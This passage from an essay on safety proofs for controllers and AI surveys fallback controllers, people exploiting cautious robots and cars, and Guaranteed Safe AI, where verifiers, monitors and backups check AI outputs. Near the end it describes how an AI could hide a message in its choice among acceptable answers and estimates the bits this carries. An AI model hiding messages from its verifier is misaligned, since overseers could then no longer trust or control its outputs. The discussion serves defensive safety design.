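The proof for the fallback controller may rest on the assumption that has just failed. Mitsch and Platzer prove two recovery theorems. In the first, the main controller proposes a bad action, and the fallback preserves the invariant by replacing that action before it has any effect. In the second, the physical system departs from the model, and a fallback that acts at the start of the departure preserves the invariant, provided that the system follows the model from then on. In the running example, this guarantee requires the disturbance to return to 0.5 or less, and a steady disturbance of 1.1 defeats the fallback as well as the main controller.

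Some recent filters have the same dependence. The disturbance estimator of van Wijk and colleagues relies on a known bound δ, and they assume that the backup controller can keep the system inside its small set under every disturbance up to δ. If δ is too low, neither the estimator's error bound nor the backup's guarantee is justified.

A designer can base the fallback on a weaker assumption, but its guarantee then covers fewer states. In the running example, a fallback designed for disturbances of up to 0.9 can keep x between −1.5 and 1.5 if it starts there. The main controller, designed for disturbances of up to 0.5, may let x range from −3.5 to 3.5. If the alarm sounds when x is 3, the fallback has no guarantee, so the designer has to either confine normal operation to the smaller interval or accept this gap in coverage.

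A backup's independence matters as much as its caution, because an identical backup can share the original's mistake, as happened on Ariane 5. Learned systems can have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that both predicts the future and scores planned actions can make the same mistake in both roles.

### False alarms and systems that cannot stop

A sensitive monitor raises false alarms. If W covers 99% of disturbances and the disturbances are independent, a controller that runs 100 times a second will have about one violation a second. Waiting for two violations in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 100 seconds, and waiting for three reduces them to about one every 2.8 hours. But in the lead-time example that starts from 3.5, the second violation leaves one step before the crossing, and the third happens at the crossing.

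Fisac and colleagues face the same choice when they set their confidence threshold. If it is high, minor deviations trigger the safety controller, and if it is low, the disturbance is more likely to exceed its bound before the safety controller acts. Interventions also slowed learning in their first experiment, because the learner gained little from data recorded while another controller was flying. Frequent alarms can still be useful to the engineers. Mitsch and Platzer treat them as a sign that the model needs revising, and in the second flight the alarms did stop once the vehicle had a better bound.

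A fallback can itself be dangerous. Mitsch and Platzer observe that a program can often suspend itself when it detects an error, but a physical system cannot go back in time and try something else. A quadrotor that switches off its motors falls. The reactors at Fukushima shut down when the earthquake struck, but their fuel still needed cooling. Ariane 5 lost guidance because its computers shut themselves down.

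When a system has no safe way to stop, engineers can sometimes have it fall back to a motion it can safely continue. In Mitsch and Platzer's flight example, an aircraft that can no longer safely fly straight enters a circular waiting pattern. It can circle only while its fuel lasts, and the proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

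## People and other agents who react to the controller

The pilot of the other aircraft in Mitsch and Platzer's example may turn for many reasons, including seeing another aircraft circling ahead. Unlike wind, people respond to a controller's policy. A safety proof that involves people therefore needs a limit on what they might do, and that limit may change once they learn how the controller behaves.

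### The freezing robot

The most cautious choice is to assume that a person might make any physically possible move. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes how control engineers do this by treating the person as a "virtual" adversary in the worst-case game, although real people rarely want a collision.

Suppose a delivery robot drives at up to 1 m/s and a person can walk at 1.5 m/s. In open space, a person who wants to collide with the robot can catch it from any starting distance, so there is no safe invariant set.

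A designer can set a weaker requirement, for example that the robot has always stopped before anyone could touch it. If the robot takes one second and half a metre to stop, a person can cover 1.5 m in that time. The robot may then move only when nobody is inside a circle of radius 1.5 m around the point where it would stop. In a crowd with one person per square metre, the circle contains seven people on average. If they are scattered at random, the circle is empty less than 0.1% of the time, so the robot hardly ever moves.

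In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem partly to cautious predictions that together block every possible movement.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that better predictions of where people will walk are not enough. Even if the planner knows everyone's path exactly, treating those paths as fixed leaves the robot with no acceptable route once enough people enter the room. Uncertainty makes this worse because each person then blocks more space. A sparse crowd can also cause trouble if people walk shoulder to shoulder, since the robot takes a long detour although they would gladly let it through. In a university dining hall,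 one robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

People get through crowds by making room for one another. Trautman therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly. He starts with a separate prediction for each, then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment,

1 − α exp(−d²/(2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two, h is about the closest that pedestrians normally come to each other, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Near-collisions become improbable, so in the most likely combinations everyone moves aside a little, including the robot.

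Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, because it would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, if someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2013) reports 488 runs in the dining hall. At close to one person per square metre, the best version of the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. This is good evidence that planning for cooperation works, and that a planner without it can be less safe as well as slower. But the joint model gives probabilities, not an invariant set, and it relies on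 people continuing to make room.

### Limits on what people may do

Designers can keep a safety proof without freezing the robot by limiting what the other agent is assumed to do. One way is to write the limits into the system's operating domain, the conditions and behavioural assumptions under which it has to work. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of aircraft collision avoidance, the domain limits each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Solving the worst-case game then proves safety against every manoeuvre within those limits. If the other pilot exceeds them, the proof no longer applies, and the people in both aircraft bear the risk, whether or not they knew of the limits.

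Without good models of people, designers have usually set very pessimistic limits on how people might behave. Bajcsy and Fisac note that this often makes systems overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on what other drivers may reasonably do, rather than everything they could do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They observe that absolute safety is impossible on a motorway, where a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Their rules instead aim to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident.

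For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f), or zero if this is negative.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least a_r, and the rule assumes that the front car never brakes harder than a_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before responding, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

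With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of one second, a = 2 m/s², a_r = 4 m/s² and a_f = 8 m/s², the gap is 103 m. A driver who follows the common two-second rule would leave 60 m.

The proof is an invariance argument, and it is short if the response time is zero. Let

h = gap + v_f²/(2a_f) − v_r²/(2a_r),

which is zero or more when the gap is long enough. Suppose the rear car brakes at a_r and the front car brakes at some rate c. The gap changes at a rate of v_f − v_r, the second term falls at a rate of v_f c/a_f, and the shrinking third term adds v_r. In total, h changes at a rate of v_f(1 − c/a_f). This is never negative as long as c is at most a_f, so a gap that is long enough stays long enough.

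If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap is about 11 m too short, and the rear car hits it at about 9.5 m/s. A driver who cuts in can also remove most of the gap at once. The rules then require the automated car to brake to restore the gap, and they hold the driver who cut in responsible for any collision. RSS therefore determines who is to blame when somebody breaks the assumption, but the passengers of the car that obeyed the rules can still be hurt.

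A third way to restrict the opponent is to predict the person's moves with a model and adjust how much the controller relies on it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a model that scores each move by how well it serves the person's presumed goal and assigns it a probability proportional to e^(β × score). A large β means that the person nearly always makes the best-scoring move, while β = 0 makes all moves equally likely. The robot estimates β as it watches the person.

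For example, suppose a person can walk straight to the door, with a score of 0, or make a small or large detour, with scores of −1 and −2. If β is 3, the probabilities of these routes are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to β being 3 or 0. If the person walks straight, the probability that β is 3 rises to 74%. If the person makes the large detour, it falls to 0.7%, and the robot then treats all movements as almost equally likely.

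This assumption monitor widens the prediction instead of switching controllers. It guarantees that the probability of a collision, as calculated from the model, stays below a chosen threshold, with a worst-case allowance for the robot's own tracking errors. If someone behaves typically until the last moment and then turns into the robot's path, β is still high when they turn, and that person bears most of the risk. If β falls towards zero for many people at once, the robot may freeze again.

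### When the limit depends on the policy

All three approaches fix the limits on people's behaviour before choosing the controller's policy. If people adapt to the policy, the limits also depend on it. A policy-dependent disturbance set W(π) contains the disturbances that can occur when the controller follows policy π and others have had time to react to it.

In the running example, let x be an automated car's distance from its planned place in merging traffic, and let w be the effect of drivers who squeeze in. A designer studies traffic around an older controller, which sometimes refused to yield, and finds that w never exceeds 0.5, which gives a safe radius of 3.5. But the new controller always yields. If other drivers learn this and push harder, so that w reaches 1.1, it exceeds the critical size of 1 and no safe set exists.

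The designer's measurements and proof may both be correct, but the data describe W(π) for the old policy, so collecting more data under that policy would not help.

For a proof to cover people who adapt, a set S has to meet this condition:

for every x in S and every w in W(π), the next state under π is in S.

The invariant must hold under the behaviour that the policy π induces in people and other agents. This condition resembles robust positive invariance, except that changing π changes both the controller's actions and the disturbances it must withstand.

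When people react to the controller's policy, there may be no single largest safe set. The earlier argument for one relied on combining the actions of several invariant sets, but that combination is a new policy, and people may react to it in a new way. The backward recursion also fails because it chooses actions state by state against a fixed W, while people's reactions may depend on the whole policy.

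Strengthening the controller can lead other agents to push harder than it can withstand. Suppose a central bank defends its peg with u = −0.4x, capped at 1.2, against traders who push with up to 0.5. This keeps x within 2.5 if it starts at 0, and would withstand pushes of up to 0.6. The bank then switches to u = −0.6x with the same cap, which would withstand pushes of up to 0.8. But a stronger defence may make it cheaper to bet against the peg, because a trader whose bet fails can soon buy the currency back at nearly the price they sold it for. If traders respond by pushing with 0.9, x passes the limit of 5 on the fifteenth step.

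Economists know a general version of this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy doesn't reliably predict the effects of another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. For example, a government might observe that unemployment is low when inflation is high, and raise inflation to reduce unemployment. Once people expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the relationship may disappear.

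Lucas proposed modelling what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving people's behaviour from that. Physical limits are the easiest such facts to find for a safety proof. A car can't brake harder than its tyres allow, whatever the car behind it does. A W based on physical limits contains W(π) for every policy, so the ordinary proofs apply, but it is often so large that the robot freezes. Using a smaller W requires a model of how people respond.

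### A model of drivers who exploit caution

In *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022) provide such a model for encounters between human drivers and automated cars. Each side gives way or pushes ahead. They obtain payoffs and risks by simulating two cars on a narrow road with gravel at the sides. A car's payoff is the distance it covers minus the cost of fuel for accelerating. Cars that drift onto the gravel may crash, and the danger grows with their speed. The crash risk is the probability that either car crashes during the encounter.

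They study four types of encounter. The table gives the figures for Type A, which they compare to a junction with stop signs.

| Human driver | Automated car | Driver's payoff | Car's payoff | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives way | gives way | 65.51 | 65.51 | 0.00078 |
| pushes ahead | gives way | 96.80 | 17.93 | 0.00109 |
| gives way | pushes ahead | 17.93 | 96.80 | 0.00109 |
| pushes ahead | pushes ahead | −69.23 | −69.23 | 0.00147 |

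Drivers in the model care about their payoff but don't account for crash risk, because crashes are too rare for them to estimate from experience. Over many encounters, they shift towards whichever behaviour has given the higher payoff. Zhang and colleagues model this shift as the rate of change of p, the share of drivers who give way. They use three standard rules from evolutionary game theory, in which drivers copy others who do better, compare each option with the average, or compare the two options directly. They also combine the three rules.

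All the rules depend on how much more a driver earns by giving way than by pushing ahead. If the automated car gives way with probability q, the difference is

D = q(65.51 − 96.80) + (1 − q)(17.93 + 69.23).

A controller designed for the worst case always gives way, so q = 1 and D = −31.29. Under the first rule, the share p changes at the rate Dp(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and 1. The other rules also multiply D by something positive, so p keeps falling and can level off only at p = 0, where the rate is zero. The proof requires only that pushing ahead has the higher payoff against a car that gives way, and that giving way has the higher payoff against a car that pushes ahead.

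The crash risk per encounter rises 40%, from 0.00078 when drivers always give way to 0.00109 when they always push ahead. Zhang and colleagues start their simulation with 90% of drivers giving way and a risk of about 0.00081, which then climbs towards 0.00109.

When a human driver pushes ahead, the automated car has to move onto the gravel to keep its safety distance, and it may crash there. A proof about the distance between the cars would remain valid, because it does not cover the danger from the gravel.

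Always giving way is still safer than pushing ahead against a driver who also pushes ahead, which has a risk of 0.00147. The shift also doesn't raise the risk in every type of encounter. In Type C, an ordinary lane change, it raises the risk from 0.00058 to 0.00073. In Type B, a narrow road with hazards such as falling rocks, it lowers the risk from 0.00147 to 0.00134, because a driver who goes first shortens the negotiation. In Type D, a lane change at high speed, the risk falls from 0.00057 to 0.00044. So in two of the four types, always giving way is safest in the long run, even though drivers exploit it.

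### Giving people a reason to cooperate

To counter exploitation, Zhang and colleagues propose a policy that sometimes pushes ahead. D is zero when q is about 0.74, which they call L. If the car gives way more often than that, drivers gain by pushing ahead. If it gives way less often, they gain by giving way. Their policy sets

q = L − G(p* − p),

where p* is the desired share of drivers who give way and G is a positive constant. If fewer drivers give way than desired, the car yields less often until the share recovers. They prove that p then converges to p* and q to L, from any starting share strictly between 0 and 1.

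The choice of target follows the condition for policy-dependent disturbances. Zhang and colleagues consider only combinations of p and q at which drivers have no reason to change further. Among those whose risk is within a set tolerance, they choose the one with the highest total payoff. In Type A, the target is for all drivers to give way. The table compares long-run outcomes calculated from the Type A payoffs and risks. The second policy aims for the game's mixed equilibrium, at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

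| Automated car's policy | Drivers who give way | Car gives way | Crash risk | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give way | 0% | 100% | 0.00109 | 114.7 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 74% | 74% | 0.00095 | 105.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 74% | 0.00086 | 126.7 |

The new policy is better in the long run, but the theorem doesn't cover the transition. If 90% of drivers give way at first and G is 1, the car begins by giving way in 64% of encounters, and the initial crash risk is about 0.00093, compared with 0.00081 if the car always gave way. The new policy therefore puts the first drivers it meets at more risk in order to lower the risk for later ones.

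The policy also requires the car to ignore its safety distance in about a quarter of encounters, even when every human driver is giving way. An engineer who treats the distance as a hard limit could not accept this, and an insurer or a court might not either. The policy depends on payoffs that nobody can measure exactly, but it still works fairly well when the estimates are wrong. If G is 1 and the designer overestimates L by 0.05, 5% of drivers push ahead.

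These results all come from simulation. The model has infinitely many drivers and automated cars, and its payoffs never change. The drivers are short-sighted, have only two options, and do not change their minds during an encounter. A real driver might remember one frightening encounter for years, or be courteous to a timid automated car. The results show that worst-case caution can raise the risk, but not that it does so on real roads.

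### Evidence from people

Zhang and colleagues cite two experiments that support their concern, though neither put anybody at risk of a crash. Shirado and Christakis (2020) placed automated players in a network of people playing a cooperation game. When the automated players always cooperated, people exploited them, and most people eventually stopped cooperating. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that people cooperated less when they realised they were dealing with a machine.

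The dining-hall runs seem to show the opposite, since a robot that expected cooperation did well. The payoffs could explain the difference. Someone carrying a tray loses almost nothing by stepping aside and gains little by cutting off a robot, while a driver who pushes in gains a place in the queue. If people do better by giving way than by pushing ahead against a robot that always yields, D is positive and, by the same calculation, people move towards full cooperation. A designer could therefore ask, for each task, what people stand to gain from a robot's caution.

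People can also share control with the machine. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a safety filter on 83 people driving in a realistic racing simulator. The filter uses a neural network trained to estimate the safety value, where failure means leaving the track or hitting another car. It changes the driver's steering, throttle and brake as little as it can while keeping the estimated value after the action at least 0.7 times its present level. A conventional filter, tested for comparison, does nothing until the estimate reaches zero and then takes over completely.

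Each participant drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with the assigned form of assistance and five more without help. Twenty-nine people had the new filter, 29 the conventional one and 25 no filter. None of them knew which group they were in.

Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures, and significantly fewer than those without a filter. They also had fewer than those with the conventional filter, but not significantly. The new filter intervened more often than the conventional one (30.3% of the driving time against 19.7%), but its average correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers felt significantly more in control with the new filter than with the conventional one, and were more satisfied. Both assisted groups were slightly slower in the final session, which may indicate over-reliance, but this difference was not significant either.

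The study supports worst-case thinking in one respect. Making a controller robust to anything a person might do is practical when the controller can override that person. The filter makes no assumption about what the driver will do because it can override any action the driver takes.

The filter can't override the other car. Oh and colleagues decided not to treat the opponent as an adversary, because an adversary could always cause a collision by swerving sideways, so the filter would have made overtaking impossible. They say a guarantee against collisions is incompatible with racing. The new filter reduced collisions, but not significantly.

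Bajcsy and Fisac still argue that an AI system should keep people safe whatever they might conceivably do, including in "appropriately pessimistic" cases. They call deciding how much pessimism is appropriate an open challenge. The racing study could not answer this question because the opponent was a computer-controlled car and each participant drove for only twenty minutes. Measuring W(π) would require observing the people around a controller for long enough that they learn how it behaves and change their own behavior.

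## Safety proofs for general AI that rest on a world model

Drivers and pedestrians adapt even to machines that do a single job. A general AI system can affect people in many more ways, because it can write software, give advice or plan an experiment, and a proof of its safety needs a model of every way that matters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such proofs. David Dalrymple, who was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, calls his version of this approach Safeguarded AI. His co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

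### A verifier between the AI and the world

AI developers mostly judge safety by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Engineers brought the rate below 0.4% per decade once they had a better theory of structures.

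The proposal has three core parts. A world model formally describes the environment and is used to work out the possible consequences of each AI output. A safety specification defines which consequences are acceptable. If the world model is right, a verifier proves that an output meets the specification, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. During operation, a monitor looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system takes over if it finds any. The running example contains all of these parts.

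| Part of the proposal | Counterpart in the running example |
|---|---|
| World model | x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with w between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Safety specification | x stays between −5 and 5 |
| Verifier | the check that the next state will be between −3.5 and 3.5 |
| Monitor | the check that the last disturbance was within 0.5 |
| Backup system | the full correction towards 0 |

If the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, as a safety filter does, it doesn't have to analyze the AI's parameters, and nobody has to understand how the AI produces its outputs. This answers a common objection, which Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a small AI model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully handle.

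Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to search for the proofs, so the verifier does not have to find them. A faulty proof does no harm, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can reject it.

An approval can also expire. If the verifier has not renewed it by the end of a limited period, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. The paper gives a simple estimate of how much a shorter period helps. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The proof does not supply ε, so the designer has to get it from another source.

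### Why the model need not be exact

Nobody will ever have an exact model of a hospital or an economy, so Dalrymple and colleagues ask, where feasible, for a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If a proof shows that no step allowed by the model leaves a set of states, then no real step leaves it either, even if the model never predicts a step precisely.

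Suppose the true growth in the running example is 26% a step and there are no disturbances. A designer using a nearly correct model, with 20% growth and no disturbances, can prove that the interval from −5 to 5 is invariant. In fact, even the strongest correction at x = 5 leaves the state at 5.1, outside the interval. The earlier model is much vaguer, allowing any growth from 10% to 30% and disturbances of up to 0.5, but it includes the real system, so the interval from −2 to 2 certified with it is safe.

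Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, makes the same distinction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50 can be accurate without being exact, and that prediction is enough for the proof if the limit is 50.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI, and would probably be too complicated for anyone to inspect. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check that the specification holds for every combination. These sets together form a disturbance set W. If W is too small, it omits things that people do, but making it too large leaves the verifier unable to approve anything.

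### Ignorance as a set of distributions

When some of the uncertainty is ordinary chance, using only a set of possible behaviours discards information. Imprecise probability describes chance by a probability distribution and ignorance by a set of such distributions. This set is an ambiguity set with the same worst-case rule as before, applied to a whole world model instead of to the noise.

Suppose an AI that manages a power grid must handle an overload. It can reroute power through an old line or cut off one district. The records do not show whether anyone has maintained the line, so the world model contains one probability distribution for each case. The specification allows at most a 5% chance of a wider blackout.

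| Action | Blackout risk if the line was maintained | Blackout risk if it was neglected | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute through the old line | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Cut off one district | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A designer who uses a single distribution has to choose a probability that the line was neglected. At 10%, rerouting has a blackout risk of 2.9% and passes. At 30%, the risk is 6.7% and it fails, so the result depends on a probability that nobody knows. The worst-case rule doesn't need that probability. It rejects rerouting and approves cutting off the district, which has a 4% risk whether or not the line was neglected. However, the district then loses power even if the line was fine.

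The rule stops being useful if the set contains a distribution under which no action helps. If the neglected line is replaced with a case in which saboteurs control the switches and a blackout is certain whatever the AI does, the worst case is 100% for both actions. The verifier has to reject both, and the difference between a 1% risk and a 4% risk no longer affects the decision. A designer willing to assign sabotage a probability of 1% would still get useful figures, about 2% for rerouting and 5% for cutting off the district. An imprecise model therefore helps only if some action is acceptable under every distribution in it, just as a disturbance set W helps only if some invariant set exists.

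Infra-Bayesian models, which Vanessa Kosoy and others developed, extend this idea to systems that learn. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe one part of the world, such as how the line behaves, and leave the weather and the customers unspecified. Such a hypothesis can be true without being complete, because the real distribution only has to lie in the set.

### A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

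A method that keeps a set of theories without weights learns very slowly. If inspectors test the old line and it passes, a neglected line could have passed too, so the worst case for rerouting remains 20%. That figure changes only when the inspectors see a result that a neglected line could never produce. A Bayesian method gives each theory a weight and adjusts it after every test according to how well the theory predicted the result.

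Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bengio's proposal for a "cautious scientist" AI that works in this way. Exact weights are usually impossible to compute, so a neural network learns to estimate them for a large family of theories. The estimates should approach the exact weights with more training, which can continue while the system is in use. A verifier could then estimate how much harm a proposed action would cause under the plausible theories.

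If the Bayesian weights on the theories are exact, Ville's inequality gives an upper limit on the probability of harm. Suppose the true theory starts with weight p > 0. The expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises, so the chance that its weight ever falls below δp is at most δ. The verifier keeps every theory whose weight is at least δ times its starting value and takes the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, this limit is valid at every moment, however long the system runs. This holds even if the observations depend on one another and on what the AI does.

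In the grid example, let both cases start with a weight of 50% and let δ be 5%. A maintained line passes an inspection 90% of the time and a neglected one 30% of the time, so each pass triples the odds that the line was maintained. After three passes the weight of neglect is 3.6%, which is above the threshold of 2.5%, and the worst case for rerouting is still 20%. After the fourth pass the weight is 1.2%, so the verifier drops the theory of neglect and the limit falls to 1%.

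All this assumes that the true theory is on the list. Suppose the line is sound, but a switch that nobody inspects is faulty and rerouting would cause a blackout 30% of the time. The line keeps passing inspection, so the weight of the "maintained" theory approaches 100% and the calculated limit on the blackout risk settles at 1%. More inspections only make the verifier more confident in this wrong answer, and the first evidence against it would come from rerouting the power.

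Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether a learned collection of theories gives enough weight to specific models from the scientific literature. This would reveal that a known theory is missing, but not one that nobody has thought of. Adding a theory that "something else is wrong" and harm is certain raises the limit on the probability of harm to 100% until that theory loses its weight. It can lose weight only if its predictions fail, and a theory this vague makes hardly any.

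### Moving the difficulty into the model

Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that the proposal has only "moved" the original problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on direct threat modelling, listing the harms people worry about and asking why each would or wouldn't occur. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives an example of how much a proof can leave out. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only faults internal to the program. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

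Dickson's most detailed example is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that only a simulation of an entire human body, run over years of simulated time, could predict precisely what a new virus would do. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a guarantee needs far less than a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it is enough to show that no protein it encodes can let it into a cell by interacting with a protein on the surface of human cells. This requires modelling each pair of proteins on a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximation rules out some safe cases along with the unsafe ones.

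Control theory supports Ammann on the principle. We can prove that a robot stays upright without predicting the next gust, as long as we have a reliable limit on gusts. But Dickson also mentions that a DNA sequence could do harm if someone inserted it into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A model of how viruses enter cells leaves that route out. It may be sound for infection, but however cautiously it treats the proteins, it does not over-approximate the harm a synthesiser can do. The forgotten delay in the running example was the same type of omission, and no plausible widening of W could make up for it.

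As Hatfield-Dodds says, these proofs move the difficulty to the world model, but that can still be worthwhile. Biologists can criticise a model of cell entry without understanding the AI that proposes the sequences, and developers can reuse the model for the next AI system, whereas they have to run new tests on each one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every argument for safety relies on beliefs about the world, so if nobody can build a model good enough to guarantee a property, presumably nobody can guarantee it by other means. They may be right about guarantees, but Hatfield-Dodds is comparing ways to spend limited time, and an informal list of threats may reveal an overlooked route to harm sooner than a formal model does.

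They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI has to plan very reliably to be a serious danger, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

Dickson accepts that guarantees may be possible for rough approximations over short periods, but he does not think they would cover the serious threats. Ammann replies that even short-term guarantees help a lot if a fallback is ready. In one version of the Simplex architecture, the verifier checks only that the next couple of steps leave the system in a state from which a simple baseline controller can recover.

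Safety depends on what the verifier requires at the end of each period. If it approves any state from which some controller can stay within the limit for five more steps, it repeats the mistake of stopping the backward recursion early, and by the time it refuses to renew the approval, it may be too late. In the running example, the verifier must instead require that x stays between −3.5 and 3.5, where the baseline controller can keep it forever. With short periods, the verifier doesn't have to predict a complicated AI far ahead, but the baseline still needs a proof with no time limit.

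A baseline controller also cannot recover from many outputs of a general AI. A grid operator can reconnect a district, but nobody can withdraw a published recipe for a toxin or be sure of deleting a program that has copied itself to other people's computers. Approval of such an output has to cover all its later effects, even if the AI runs for only a minute.

Ammann's example of a useful rough model is the simulation used to train a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which represented the soft rubber on the bat by three extra springs. Nobody has proved a bound on the model's error, but a monitor could detect when the ball behaves differently from the simulation and switch to a backup. If the monitor reacts late, the robot loses a point, whereas with a new pathogen, the first evidence that the model is wrong could be an outbreak. A designer can gain warning time by keeping the system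 further from the safety limit, but must then approve fewer actions.

A backup controller can also rely on the same false assumption as the main controller. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup to have its own, less demanding specification and its own world model that assumes less about the surroundings. This is the right remedy, though assuming less usually means the guarantee covers fewer states.

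Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a world model, suggest corrections and look for surprising consequences, while human experts keep the final text readable and under their control. Dickson grants that AI is good at finding proofs but thinks the bottleneck is the models and the measurements. He argues that specialists have already put something like millions of hours into these, so human-level AI would only amount to more specialists.

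AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, as Dickson expected, but this does not settle the argument about models. A search for counterexamples, like a log of past disturbances, can refute an assumed limit but not confirm it. The search may be most useful for finding omissions, which human reviewers easily miss, provided the AI assistant running it does not share the blind spots of the AI whose outputs the model is meant to check.

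An AI might also hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. To prevent this, Ammann would accept a solution only with a proof that it is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A looser rule would limit the number of acceptable answers. If 1,024 answers are acceptable, each choice can carry ten bits, and a thousand such choices can carry about 1,250 characters of text.

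Ammann limits the claim to fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as power grids, supply chains and critical software. This excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving software and self-driving cars, but he and Ammann still disagree about physical systems such as DNA synthesisers. The 2024 paper makes broader claims than Ammann's reply, and its examples include household robots and medical diagnosis.

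### Conversation as a worst-case game

Bajcsy and Fisac address the case that Ammann sets aside. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave. The advice does no immediate harm, but a safe chatbot would already specify a microwave-safe bowl.

They treat the conversation as a system whose state has three parts: the state of the outside world, the person's internal state (including beliefs and intentions), and the AI's internal state z, which for a chatbot could be a list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far. A message from either side can change all three. Because the person's beliefs are part of the state, the model can represent someone who comes to trust the chatbot too much or learns to exploit it. This is one way to include people's adaptation in the game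 instead of fixing W in advance.

The AI cannot see the person's beliefs and sees only parts of the world, so Bajcsy and Fisac define safety only in terms of z. A state z is safe if the AI has some policy that keeps z out of a failure set forever, whatever the person does within a range that the designer allows. They want this range to cover any conceivable behaviour. Taken literally, that would make it hard for a chatbot to recommend a kitchen knife, so they let the designer narrow the range, for example by excluding knowingly harmful actions. As with the rules for self-driving cars, the designer then has to decide whose mistakes the system must withstand.

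To solve the game, the designer needs a model of how z changes after each exchange, a list of allowed human responses for every z, and a margin l(z) that is negative in the failure set. The safety value V then has to satisfy

V(z) = max over the AI's actions, min over allowed responses, of the smaller of l(z) and the average of V(next z).

The average is over what the AI might observe about the outside world, so only the person's responses are treated as worst-case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-item replies, and z can have thousands of components, so no computer can solve the problem exactly. Bajcsy and Fisac propose approximate methods, such as training two neural networks against each other, one acting as the AI and the other as the most troublesome person allowed.

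Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter built on such a game works if it correctly determines whether its fallback policy would keep z out of the failure set. From any starting state that passes this test, no allowed behaviour leads to failure, whatever messages the main AI proposes. But the theorem covers only z, and the person can be harmed without any trace in z. They give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and does not detect its effect on the user, a case in which the filter's guarantee would still hold.

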